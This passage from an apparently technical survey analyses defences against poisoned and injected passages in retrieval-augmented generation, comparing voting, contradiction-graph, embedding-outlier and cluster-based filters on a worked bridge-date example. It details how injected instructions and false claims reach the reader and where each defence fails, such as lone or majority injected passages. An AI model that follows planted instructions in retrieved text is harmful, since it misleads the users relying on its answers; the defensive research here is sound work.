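| Case | Years by rank | Keywords RobustRAG keeps | Ranks ReliabilityRAG keeps | Year in the kept passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1931, none, 1931, 1931, 1947 | 1931 | 1, 3, 4 | 1931 |
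| B | 1931, none, 1931, 1947, 1947 | 1931 and 1947 | 1, 3 | 1931 |
| B, reordered | 1947, 1931, none, 1931, 1947 | 1931 and 1947 | 1, 5 | 1947 |
| C | 1931, none, 1947, 1947, 1947 | 1947 | 3, 4, 5 | 1947 |

In case B, two passages support each year, so the tie-break selects the year with the top-ranked passage, even when its other passage ranks last. In case C, the reader receives only injected text.

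The tie-break is useful only if injected passages tend to rank low. Shen and colleagues defend this assumption for web search by arguing that search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, and that the first result is harder for an attacker to take over than the tenth. The assumption is weaker for a private collection, where rank usually measures how closely a passage matches the question, and an attacker can write passages to match it. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, injected passages took nearly all the top places. Even Shen and colleagues' own tests used ranks from a relevance model that re-sorted Google snippets.

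Relying on rank also makes the defence weaker when an injected passage reaches the top. For lists of 50 passages, Shen and colleagues draw 20 samples of two passages each, favouring higher ranks, and run the same selection on the 20 resulting answers. In one test, an injected passage at rank 1 was in the final selection for 61.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% at rank 50.

### How many mistakes the contradiction model can make

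If the contradiction model were perfect and all benign passages agreed, the largest set would contain exactly the benign passages whenever they outnumbered the injected ones. As before, a passage that gives no year does not count, so case B is still a tie.

Real contradiction models make mistakes. Let ε₁ be the highest probability that the model reports a contradiction between two benign answers, and ε₂ the highest probability that it misses one between a benign answer and an injected one. Let b be the number of benign passages. Theorem 1 of *ReliabilityRAG* requires that at most one fifth of the passages are injected, and that for some constants μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1,

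ε₁ < μ / b and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)b − 1) / ((1 + δ)eb),

where e is about 2.718. The probability that an injected passage gets into the largest set then shrinks exponentially as k grows. With two injected passages out of ten and μ = 1/4, the model may report false contradictions at most about 3% of the time and miss real ones at most about 23% of the time.

The proof has two parts. First, each false contradiction removes at most one passage from the benign set, so the set stays large after a few of them. Second, an injected passage can join a large set only if the model misses every contradiction between it and the benign passages in that set. If the model independently misses each contradiction 20% of the time, the probability that it misses all of them for five benign passages is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

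That calculation, like the proof, treats the five misses as independent. Their independence is doubtful because all five comparisons involve the same injected answer, and wording that confuses the model once is likely to confuse it again.

The theorem also holds only when k is "large enough", so Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs per setting for lists of 10 and 20 passages. They set the rate of false contradictions at 5% and the rate of missed contradictions at 20% or 40%, which is outside the range the theorem covers at these sizes. The chance that a largest set contained an injected passage stayed near zero with up to about three injected passages out of 10, or seven out of 20.

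The simulations also assume that errors are independent and that every benign passage answers the question. In the researchers' data, only 31% of the passages retrieved for Natural Questions and 26% of those retrieved for RealtimeQA contained a correct answer word for word. At these rates, a list of ten would have about three useful passages, so three injected ones would be enough for a tie.

### Results with one injected passage

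The main experiments placed one injected passage among ten, at either the highest or the lowest rank. In the results below, that passage contains a planted instruction and the reader is GPT-4o-mini. The Natural Questions columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the biography columns show the quality of short biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o graded both.

| System | Natural Questions, no attack | Injected at rank 1 | Injected at rank 10 | Biographies, no attack | Injected at rank 1 | Injected at rank 10 |
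| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG reduced accuracy on Natural Questions by only 0.6 points when there was no attack, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack. RobustRAG was almost as accurate under attack at rank 1, but it reduced accuracy by six points when there was no attack.

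The benefit was much smaller for false claims, which are the main target of consistency checks. When the injected passage made a false claim instead of giving an instruction, the undefended system answered 58.6% of questions correctly with the passage at rank 1 and 63.6% with it at rank 10. ReliabilityRAG raised these figures to 64.2% and 65.8%. GPT-4o-mini was usually not misled by a single false passage even without the defense, so there was less lost accuracy to recover.

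Another of the researchers' tests suggests that detecting contradictions is only part of why the method works. They reversed each of the contradiction model's verdicts with probability one half, which made the verdicts random. With an instruction at rank 10, Mistral 7B still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 12% with no defence and 60% with the real verdicts. With the instruction at rank 1, it answered 55% correctly with random verdicts, 49% with no defence and 68% with the real verdicts.

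A likely explanation is that random edges leave a small, random set of passages that often excludes a lone injected one by chance. Such chance exclusion would help much less against several injected passages, so results with a single one probably overstate how well the contradiction model works.

### Search results that change over time

Web search results change from week to week, and the correct answers to some questions change too. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to this setting by replacing the yes-or-no edges with graded scores and carrying the previous answer forward.

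RADAR also starts from isolated answers. A contradiction model scores how strongly each pair of answers entail each other and how strongly they contradict. A passage gets a high centrality score if its answer agrees with others that themselves have high scores. The system then divides the passages into kept and dropped so as to minimise

the sum of Sᵢ over dropped passages + the sum of Fᵢ over kept passages + the sum of Mᵢⱼ over separated pairs.

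Sᵢ is the passage's centrality, reduced for lower ranks. Fᵢ is its average contradiction with the other passages, weighted toward central ones. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly two answers entail each other, and the stronger the entailment, the larger the penalty for keeping one and dropping the other. Choosing which answers to keep is a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. Standard algorithms solve this exactly and quickly.

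For a single search, RADAR's results are much like those of ReliabilityRAG. It keeps 1931 in case A and 1947 in case C, and in case B the outcome depends on rank and on small differences in the scores. The two methods also scored similarly in tests on RealtimeQA with ten passages and a DeepSeek model as the reader. With an instruction at rank 1, both answered 69% of questions correctly, and with one at rank 10, RADAR scored 75% and ReliabilityRAG 74%.

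The previous answer makes more of a difference. It enters the network as an extra node, and the system updates its belief in that answer with Bayes' rule. If π is the average support for the old answer in the previous search and L is its average support among the new passages, the updated belief is

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)).

Suppose last week's search gave case A and the system answered 1931. Three of the four passages with a year supported that answer, so π = 0.75. If this week's search gives case B, then L = 0.5 and the belief stays at 0.75, which helps to break the tie in favour of 1931. If it gives case C, then L = 0.25 and the belief drops to 0.5. The old answer then no longer affects the choice, and the system answers 1947, the year given in three passages.

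That is the right response if the question is who runs a company that has just replaced its chief executive. But the system cannot distinguish reports of such a change from three injected passages that appeared during the week.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 questions whose answers change over time, with 50 web pages for each question and date. With an instruction at rank 1, RADAR answered 63.6% correctly, RobustRAG 61.3% and ReliabilityRAG 53.6%. With a false claim at rank 1, RADAR again scored 63.6% and ReliabilityRAG scored 53.9%, but RobustRAG dropped to 45.0%. In this comparison, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG received all the pages from earlier dates as well as the new ones, which neither was designed to handle. When the other systems received only the previous answer instead of the earlier pages, RADAR still had the highest accuracy under an instruction at rank 1.

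### Comparing whole passages

A detector can also look for contradictions between passages directly, without generating an answer from each one. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* uses this check as one of five signals.

A contradiction between two passages doesn't show which one is wrong. In case A, the 1947 passage contradicts all three passages that say 1931, so a rule that flagged every passage in a contradiction would flag all four to catch one. *Trustworthy RAG* therefore restricts its pairwise checks so that a single bad passage cannot raise the suspicion scores of its neighbours.

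Counting contradictions would identify the injected passage in case A, where each benign passage has at most one contradiction. It would not work in case B, where every passage that gives a year has two.

Whole passages are also harder to compare than short answers. The contradiction model in *Trustworthy RAG* assigned a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to unrelated texts as well as to real contradictions. A passage about the bridge's paint could therefore be flagged as contradicting one about its opening. This error is less likely with answers drawn from each passage separately, because they all respond to the same question.

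With all five signals combined, the detector caught all 15 documents containing planted instructions. It caught eight of the 15 in which the attacker had added a contradicting sentence, and none of the 15 in which the attacker had swapped a name or number in place. Changing 1931 to 1947 would be an attack of this last kind.

*Trustworthy RAG* attributes the failure to the lack of any visible trace in the text. The test may also have contributed, since each question had only one source document, so probably no second passage stated the original value. In a collection of secure-coding rules, where an altered value could clash with other rules, the detector caught 58% of the swaps, but only 29% of the items it flagged there had been altered.

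### Long answers and questions that need several passages

A vote among answers from separate passages works well when the answer is a year. If the user instead asks for a history of the Harlan Bridge, one passage might describe its design, another its opening and a third a flood. Most of the facts would then appear only once, and a keyword filter that requires two mentions would delete them.

The keywords that survive also lose their context. If several passages say that work began in 1928 and the bridge opened in 1931, the final prompt contains "1928" and "1931" but may not indicate which date belongs to which event. In Xiang and colleagues' tests without an attack, the keyword version lowered Mistral 7B's score for biographies from 78.4 to 64.8. The probability version, with a margin of 1, scored 71.2 because it preserves word order as the model generates the answer.

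ReliabilityRAG avoids most of this loss by returning to the full passages, which explains its much higher biography scores. It still has to decide whether two isolated biographies contradict each other, and Shen and colleagues note that current contradiction models are trained mainly on pairs of sentences. A single label for two long texts cannot show that they agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth. Choosing a single consistent set also makes little sense when honest sources disagree.

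Returning to the full passages also gives up some of the protection of isolation. If an injected passage gets through the selection, the reader model processes it alongside the others, as it would in an undefended system. RobustRAG never puts passages from different groups in the same prompt.

Reading each passage in isolation can also make a question unanswerable. Someone might ask when the longest bridge designed by a particular engineer opened. If one passage names the bridge and another gives its opening year, the model will output "I don't know" for both. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on each, but they leave this to future work.

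### The cost of one call per passage

With ten passages, the keyword version of RobustRAG calls the reader eleven times instead of once. Running time grows less than elevenfold because each isolated prompt is short and the calls can run in parallel. On one graphics processor, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as the undefended system.

ReliabilityRAG raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with Mistral 7B and ten passages. The isolated answers took 0.27 seconds of that, the contradiction checks took 0.03 seconds, and the search for the largest set took less than a thousandth of a second. In *SilentRetrieval*, combining isolated voting with two retrieval-stage defences reduced attack success to 25.6% with five passages and took six times as long as using no defence. With ten passages, the combination reduced attack success to 21.3% and took eleven times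 as long.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra calls by taking a majority over embeddings. It forms every subset of a fixed size from the retrieved passages and represents each subset by the embeddings of its members. It then looks for the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets, and gives the reader model a weighted average of that subset's embeddings. When 20% of the retrieved passages were injected on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, attack success was 1% and accuracy was 71%.

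The guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be free of injected passages, which is stricter than requiring more than half of the passages to be clean. With ten passages and subsets of two, 28 of the 45 subsets are clean if two passages are injected, but only 21, less than half, are clean if three are injected. With five passages, the condition holds in case A but fails in case B.

Even when the condition holds, Tan and colleagues prove only a limit on how far an attack can move the combined embedding. Changing a year in a passage from 1931 to 1947 barely moves the passage's embedding, so an attack within that limit could still change the year in the answer.

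## Similarity between passages: outliers and tight clusters

Comparing passages by their embeddings takes little compute. Li and colleagues needed about 33 milliseconds to embed and compare the passages for a typical question, with no calls to the reader. But embeddings are a poor tool for checking dates, so some detectors built on them instead flag a passage that lies unusually far from the rest, and others flag a group of passages that lie unusually close together.

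These two rules can flag opposite sets of passages. The table gives invented cosine similarities for case C of the Harlan Bridge example. Passages b1 and b2 are benign; b1 gives the year 1931 and b2 gives no year. Passages x1, x2 and x3 are injected and give 1947.

| Passage | Question | b1 | b2 | x1 | x2 | x3 | Average of all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b1 | 0.84 | – | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
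| b2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | – | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| x1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.70 | – | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| x2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.93 | – | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| x3 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – | 0.94 |

If every embedding has length 1, the last column follows from the others. Each value is the sum of the passage's similarities to all five passages, counting 1 for itself, divided by the square root of the sum of similarities over all 25 pairs. For b1 that is 4.03 / √20.84, or 0.88.

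A detector that removes outliers would delete b2 and then b1, leaving only injected text, while one that removes tight groups would delete x1, x2 and x3.

### Distance from a reference point

An outlier detector has to measure distance from something. In 2024, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, used documents that the operator already trusts. The operator gathers clean documents for the questions it wants to protect and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their embeddings. A new document with embedding v gets the score

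(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ),

which is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean set. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, whereas Mahalanobis distance compares each deviation with how much the clean documents vary in that direction. Suppose their embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one axis and 0.01 along another. A deviation of 0.05 is then half a standard deviation along the wide axis and five along the narrow one.

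Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a computer cannot reliably invert a covariance matrix estimated from a modest number of documents. Xian and colleagues stabilised the matrix by blending in a multiple of the identity matrix. They flagged every document that scored above the 95th percentile of the clean set, so about 5% of similar clean documents will be flagged too. Detection was close to perfect in almost all their tests, and the method filtered out more than 95% of the passages from *PoisonedRAG*.

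They traced this success to a gap between questions and clean passages. With Contriever, a widely used retriever, the angle between a medical question and its five nearest textbook passages averaged around 70 degrees, a cosine of 0.34. Injected passages were much closer to the question, which made them stand out from the clean ones.

This check is suited to screening documents as they enter the collection, and it depends on having trusted documents for the relevant questions. The live batch cannot replace them, because its five embeddings vary along at most four directions and so provide almost no information about normal variation in the other several hundred.

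A detector without trusted documents can measure how far each passage is from the average of the retrieved batch, as *Trustworthy RAG* does. But an outlier pulls the average towards itself. If four points lie at 0 and a fifth lies at 10, their mean is 2, while their median is 0. The median resists outliers only while they are a minority. With three of the five points at 10, the median is 10 and the two points at 0 become the outliers, as in case C.

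### RAGSentinel's consensus

*RAGSentinel* applies the same idea in many dimensions, using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. It also replaces ordinary passage embeddings with a measure of how each passage changes an encoder's response to the question. The encoder is a separate model from the reader, by default an open embedding model called BGE-M3. The method has five steps:

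1. Run the encoder on the question alone, then on the question with each passage, and record how far each passage shifts the encoder's internal state.
2. Keep only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one passage, and shorten any unusually long shift.
3. Subtract the average shift from every shift. This removes what the passages have in common, which is mostly their topic, and leaves a residual for each passage.
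4. Find the geometric median of the residuals. Score each passage by how far its residual's direction differs from that of the median and from those of its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to whichever of the two measures varies more.
5. Drop passages whose score exceeds a limit, then give the reader the lowest-scoring half of the original k passages, rounded up, or fewer if fewer remain.

The limit adapts to each question. If R is the smallest score that covers half the passages, the limit lies between R and 2R, closer to 2R when the scores are tightly bunched.

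This procedure provably removes every injected passage and still fills the reader's half-sized context under certain conditions. Fewer than half of the k passages must be injected. The benign residuals must point in similar directions without cancelling out, and every injected residual must point well away from every benign one. The gap between the two groups must also be large enough to keep them separate as the limit widens from R towards 2R.

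*RAGSentinel* does not report how often real retrievals meet these conditions, but a short calculation suggests that they seldom do. Because step 3 subtracts the average, the residuals sum to zero. With one injected passage among ten, the average benign residual therefore points in the opposite direction to the injected residual and is one ninth as long. The theorem requires the average benign residual to be longer than k/(k − 2k′) times the greatest distance between any two benign residuals, where k is the number of retrieved passages and k′ is the number injected. That factor is 1.25 when one passage in ten is injected.

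Together, these two facts imply that the distance from the injected residual to the benign average must be more than 12.5 times the largest distance between any two benign residuals. Step 2 also limits the length of every shift, so this condition can hold only if the benign passages all affect the encoder in almost the same way. That is unlikely for ordinary search results, which mix useful passages with irrelevant ones.

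The filter can still work when the theorem does not apply, and in tests it usually did. With one injected passage among ten, the filter reduced attack success for false-claim passages from 32–61% to 3–11% across three readers and three sets of 100 questions. With Mistral 7B as the reader, the limit wrongly excluded 3–6% of benign passages and missed 5–10% of injected ones. The filter roughly doubled the time per question.

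Those false positive rates do not account for step 5, which withholds at least half of the passages even when none is suspicious. Clean accuracy fell by at most 5 points with Mistral 7B, but by 7 to 15 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

Performance also declined well before injected passages formed a majority. Attack success averaged 6% across the three question sets with one injected passage among ten, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four. Replacing the geometric median with the ordinary mean raised attack success from 4% to 8% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 13% on MS MARCO, but left it at 9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article.

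According to *RAGSentinel*, a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder's state that an attacker cannot erase by changing the wording. The paper's worked examples suggest that the score also responds to other things. For a question about which network broadcast a television episode, the passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage relationships. For a question about retirement accounts, a benign page that listed questions without answers scored as more suspicious than one of the two injected passages. Some of the published scores exceed 2, which the printed formula does not allow, so their order is more informative than their size. The filter still removed both injected passages in all three worked examples.

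### Why injected passages bunch together

Detectors that flag tight groups of passages rely on a side effect of the attack. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) observed that an attacker who generates several passages for one question tends to produce similar texts, and that optimising them for retrieval brings them even closer together. *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation: the passages approach the question's embedding along similar paths.

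Some of this closeness is unavoidable. If two passages each have cosine similarity c with the question, their similarity to each other is at least 2c² − 1. The minimum is 0.55 for c = 0.88 and 0.81 for c = 0.95. This applies to benign passages too, so a retriever that finds excellent matches will return a compact set even from a collection nobody has attacked. The injected passages in case C have similarities of 0.91 to 0.93, far above their minimum of 0.55, so they must share something beyond their closeness to the question.

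TrustRAG first divides the retrieved passages into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. It treats a very dense cluster as suspicious. To avoid deleting benign passages that share a cluster with an injected one, it also measures overlap in wording with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts contain in the same order. The thresholds are 0.85 for cosine similarity and 0.25 for ROUGE-L.

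Zhou and colleagues measured this stage with F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged passages that are injected). F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and is high only when recall and precision are both high. They retrieved five passages per question and tested three embedding models on three question sets.

| Injected passages added per question | F1 for finding injected passages | Benign passages kept |
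| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 67–88% |
| 1 | 2–10 | 66–86% |
| 2 | 67–90 | 69–91% |
| 3 | 78–97 | 73–93% |

The first stage almost never finds a lone injected passage. Removing the wording check raised F1 for a single injected passage to between 17 and 36, but the system then kept only about half of the benign passages. Zhou and colleagues accept the low detection rate by design and leave lone passages to a second stage, which uses the reader model's internal knowledge.

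SeCon-RAG, another defence from 2025, also divides the context into two clusters, but the version that Li and colleagues reproduced keeps the more self-consistent one. In case C, TrustRAG would delete the three injected passages if their wording overlapped enough, while SeCon-RAG would pass them to the reader. Li and colleagues found the same failure in their tests, where the injected cluster was the most coherent.

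### Rankings, graphs and sentences

BiRD looks for tight groups using rankings instead of raw similarities. The retriever first ranks passages for the question and returns 20 by default. BiRD then uses each retrieved passage as a query to get a second ranking. If an injected passage is close to the question and to the other injected passages, those passages should appear near the top of both rankings. A benign passage about the bridge's designer would retrieve other texts about the designer, in an order that has little to do with the original question.

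BiRD compares the two rankings with Spearman's correlation ρ, calculated over the n documents that appear in both:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a document's two ranks. The value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. BiRD then divides the passage's similarity to the question by 1 − ρ and removes the passage if the result exceeds 2.5. At a similarity of 0.88, a correlation of 0.8 gives 4.4 and the passage is removed, while a correlation of 0.2 gives 1.1 and it stays.

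Gao and colleagues call this correlation "context consistency" and count a high value against a passage. In a voting defence, by contrast, consistency counts in a passage's favour.

The tests of BiRD added five injected passages per question and covered three question sets, three retrievers and three readers. BiRD reduced attack success for false-claim passages from 75–95% to 6–51%. On Natural Questions, attack success was 53% when BiRD filtered only by similarity to the question, 44% when it filtered only by ranking correlation, and 16% when its score combined both. Clean accuracy fell by as much as 22 points, though it did not fall in one of the tested combinations.

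BiRD lowered the success rate of planted instructions by at most four points in any combination, and sometimes raised it. The rankings contain no information about what a passage tells the reader to do, so an instruction that does not produce the same ranking pattern can pass.

GRADA, also from 2025, represents the retrieved passages as a graph linked by their similarity to one another. It reranks them with PageRank, which scores each node by the scores of the nodes linked to it, and can also count each passage's relevance to the question. In Li and colleagues' reproduction, GRADA performed worse as relevance received more weight, because coordinated passages have to be relevant to reach the reader.

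Comparing whole passages can also miss a short injected span inside a long benign text. *EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead works with sentences, and detects malicious content by using bait text to help analyse how diverse the candidates' contexts are. It reports attack success of at most 3%. The method does not rely on the language model's internal knowledge, and it takes about 1.2 times as long as an undefended system while giving the model far fewer tokens.

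### CoordGuard step by step

The filter that Li and colleagues built, CoordGuard, makes closeness to the question part of the definition of a suspicious group. Raw similarity between passages would also pick up a dense group about some unrelated subject. CoordGuard therefore multiplies the similarity Sᵢⱼ of each pair by the weaker of the two passages' similarities to the question, sᵢ and sⱼ:

Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ).

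A highly relevant passage cannot make up for an irrelevant one in the same pair. In case C, the pair b1 and b2 gets 0.74 × 0.78 = 0.577, and the pair x1 and x2 gets 0.93 × 0.88 = 0.818.

Typical similarities vary from question to question, so CoordGuard next puts the values on a common scale. It subtracts the median of all the weighted similarities from each one and divides the result by their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from that median. The median and MAD are less sensitive to a few extreme pairs than the mean and standard deviation. In case C, the median is 0.634 and the MAD is 0.0765.

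| Pair | Weighted similarity | Normalised value | Linked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2 | 0.818 | 2.41 | Yes |
| x1, x3 | 0.810 | 2.29 | Yes |
| x2, x3 | 0.801 | 2.18 | Yes |
| b1, x1 | 0.655 | 0.27 | No |
| b1, x2 | 0.638 | 0.05 | No |
| b1, x3 | 0.630 | −0.05 | No |
| b1, b2 | 0.577 | −0.75 | No |
| b2, x3 | 0.562 | −0.95 | No |
| b2, x2 | 0.554 | −1.05 | No |
| b2, x1 | 0.546 | −1.15 | No |

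CoordGuard links every pair whose normalised value is above 1.0. Passages connected through links, directly or through other passages, form a candidate group, and a passage with no links belongs to none. Each group then gets the score

average similarity within the group × average similarity to the question × log(1 + size),

with a natural logarithm. The last factor favours groups large enough to influence the reader, and grows from 1.10 for two passages to 1.39 for three and 1.61 for four. The three injected passages score 0.92 × 0.88 × 1.386, or about 1.12.

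CoordGuard removes at most one group, the one with the highest score. In its most aggressive setting it always removes that group, and in a milder setting it does so only if the score passes a threshold set on benign retrievals.

### Why a lone passage escapes

Case A has only one injected passage, x. Suppose its similarity to the question is still 0.88, and its similarities to the three benign passages that give 1931 are 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Those three have similarities of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80 to the question, and between 0.85 and 0.87 to one another. The benign passage with no year is less similar to all of them.

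After weighting and normalisation, the three pairs of 1931 passages have values of 1.58, 1.41 and 1.11, so all three pairs link. The strongest connection for x is about 0.65, so x has no links. The 1931 passages form the only group, with a score of 0.86 × 0.82 × 1.386, or about 0.98.

In the aggressive setting, CoordGuard would delete all three passages with the correct year and leave the injected passage and one that gives no year. A threshold between 0.98 and 1.12 would keep the benign group here and remove the injected group in case C. It would also leave x in the context, because no threshold on group scores can remove a passage that belongs to no group.

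Flagging the passage furthest from the average would not reliably help either. With plausible similarities for the remaining pairs (0.72 to 0.74 between the passage with no year and the 1931 passages, and 0.70 between it and x), the passage with no year is furthest from the average and x is second. An off-topic benign passage can easily be further from the average than a false one that directly addresses the question.

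Li and colleagues measured the effect of a single injected passage by varying the number of injected passages while keeping the questions and benign passages fixed. With filtering, the reader gave the attacker's answer for 21% of questions when there was one injected passage, compared with 7% for two and 8% for three. Without filtering, the rate for one passage was 48%, so filtering helped in some of these cases, perhaps because the injected passage linked to a benign one and both were removed.

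The normalisation also explains why the aggressive setting acts on about 90% of benign contexts. Five passages make ten pairs, and by the definition of the MAD, ignoring ties, five of them lie more than one MAD from the median. CoordGuard finds no group only if all five lie below the median. Almost any context therefore contains a group that is tight relative to the context's other pairs, even if its members are not especially similar.

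Deleting a benign group lowers accuracy most when the answer comes from a single source. Among the unattacked Natural Questions queries for which filtering lowered accuracy, 80% had one source of evidence, whose passages formed the deleted group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1%, so removing duplicates beforehand would not have prevented the loss. Filtering lowered clean accuracy by 13.6 points on Natural Questions but by only 1.6 on HotpotQA.

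Replacing deleted passages with lower-ranked ones recovers some of the loss. On unattacked questions from which the filter had deleted a benign group, refilling by relevance raised accuracy from 14.5% to 27.9%, compared with 21.9% with no defense. It also raised the share of successful attacks that the filter turned into correct answers from 21% to 40%. In that test, the lower ranks contained no injected passages. When the researchers forced passages like the deleted ones into the refill, choosing by relevance brought injected text back.

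### What the score responds to

Two of Li and colleagues' tests help show what CoordGuard measures. In the first, they compared it with two ordinary outlier filters, one that flags passages with low relevance to the question and one that flags passages isolated from the others. The relevance filter removed all the injected passages in 8% of attacks and the isolation filter in 17%, compared with 73% for CoordGuard. In case C, both outlier filters would flag b2 first.

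CoordGuard also removes more passages than a filter that deletes one outlier, so the researchers ran another comparison in which every method deleted the same number. On the questions where a group had formed, CoordGuard removed all the injected passages in 83% of attacks, compared with 21% for random deletion and 2% for deleting the least relevant passages. Choosing the largest group did about as well (82%), and choosing the group closest to the question did slightly better (85%). Finding groups of relevant passages therefore seems to matter much more than the exact formula that ranks them.

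In the standard attack, all three injected passages support the same false answer in similar ways. In the other test, the researchers kept the false answer but made the passages' supporting arguments inconsistent with one another. CoordGuard's average score rose from 0.950 to 1.010, and the share of contexts in which a group formed rose from 92.1% to 94.5%. The score should have fallen if CoordGuard measured agreement among the passages' arguments.

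When each injected passage contained a different wrong answer, the average score rose again, to 1.056. A vote among isolated answers would give three such passages one vote each for three different answers, but CoordGuard rates them at least as suspicious as three that agree. All of them still mention the subject of the question, so they remain close to it and to one another. The score measures that closeness, not agreement about the answer.

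Similar wording, a similar topic and the same claim are separate properties, and even a pair of sentences can have some of them without the others. The table compares three sentences with "The Harlan Bridge opened in 1947". ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1.

| Sentence | Wording (ROUGE-L) | Topic | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Harlan Bridge opened in 1931 | 0.83 | Same | Contradicts |
| Painters chose green for the Harlan Bridge | 0.46 | Same bridge, different subject | Neither agrees nor contradicts |
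| Traffic first crossed at Harlan two years after the Second World War ended | 0.11 | Same | Agrees |

The sentence that contradicts the claim is the closest to it in wording, and the one that agrees with it is the furthest. A wording check can catch passages copied from one template, but it misses paraphrases. Comparing embeddings should show that the paraphrase is related to the claim, but distinguishing it from the contradicting sentence requires one of the slower checks, which compare isolated answers or look for contradictions.

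## Agreement with what the model already believes

The model's closed-book answer, which it gives without seeing any retrieved passages, does not depend on how many of those passages the attacker wrote, whereas a comparison among the passages does. If the model learned in training that a bridge opened in 1931, a detector can count that against a passage that gives 1947, however many other passages also give 1947.

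### From matching answers to a divergence

The simplest comparison is to ask the reader model the question twice, once alone and once with a single passage, and check whether the answers match. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, defines a model's "parametric knowledge" as its response to the query alone. A knowledge conflict is then a context that contradicts this response.

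Matching ignores how sure the reader was. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compare whole distributions of answers instead. Let p(a | q) be the probability of answer a to question q in the closed-book setting, and p(a | c, q) its probability with passage c in the prompt. Their persuasion score for the passage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

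Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log( p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ).

The score is zero if the passage doesn't change the reader model's answer probabilities, and it grows as the passage shifts probability to answers that were unlikely without it.

Suppose one reader gives 1931 a closed-book probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among 20 other years, so that 1947 gets 0.01. A second reader knows nothing about the bridge and spreads its probability evenly over 50 years. If a passage convinces the reader completely, the sum reduces to log(1/p), where p is the closed-book probability of the passage's answer. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

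| Closed-book distribution | Passage gives 1931 | Passage gives 1947 | Passage gives no year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 on 1931, 0.01 on each of 20 other years | 0.22 | 4.61 | 0 |
| 0.02 on each of 50 years | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0 |

A threshold of 2 works perfectly for the first reader. For the second, it flags every passage that gives a year and keeps only the useless one. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) illustrates the same weakness with a question about Austria's official language. If the model initially gives four options equal probability, a context that shifts it to the right answer gets the same KL score as one that shifts it to a wrong answer. The paper's own score separates the two, but it requires a target answer, which a detector doesn't know.

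The KL score also depends on how far a passage shifts the reader's answer, so a passage can contradict what the model believes and still score low. Suppose the injected passage has only a small effect on the first reader, raising 1947 from 0.01 to 0.11 and lowering 1931 to 0.70. The score is then 0.17, lower than the 0.22 for an honest passage that confirms 1931. Models do fall back on memory in this way. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that they do worse when they have to give answers that contradict their memory, except in tasks that need no knowledge. A passage with such a small effect does little harm alone, but three of them together might change the answer.

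Measuring the distributions is also awkward. Du and colleagues used only the next token's probabilities. If a model splits 1931 into "19" and "31", and 1947 into "19" and "47", both years begin with the same token and the comparison misses the change. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) samples several complete answers with and without the context and averages the divergence over all the pairs. An operator whose reader returns text but no probabilities can still compare answers.

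### Writing memory down as another passage

Two defences do the whole comparison in text. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, turn the reader's memory into a passage and let the reader weigh it against the retrieved ones:

1. The reader writes down what it knows about the question, in at most one passage by default. It may write nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The system adds this text to the retrieved passages and labels each one as memory or external.
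3. The reader sorts the passages into groups that agree, separates groups that conflict and sets irrelevant passages aside.
4. It proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable, considering the sources, how many passages agree and how thorough they are.

In one published example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage the reader model wrote from memory named Zachary Levi, and four web passages named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, so the retrieved passages corrected its memory.

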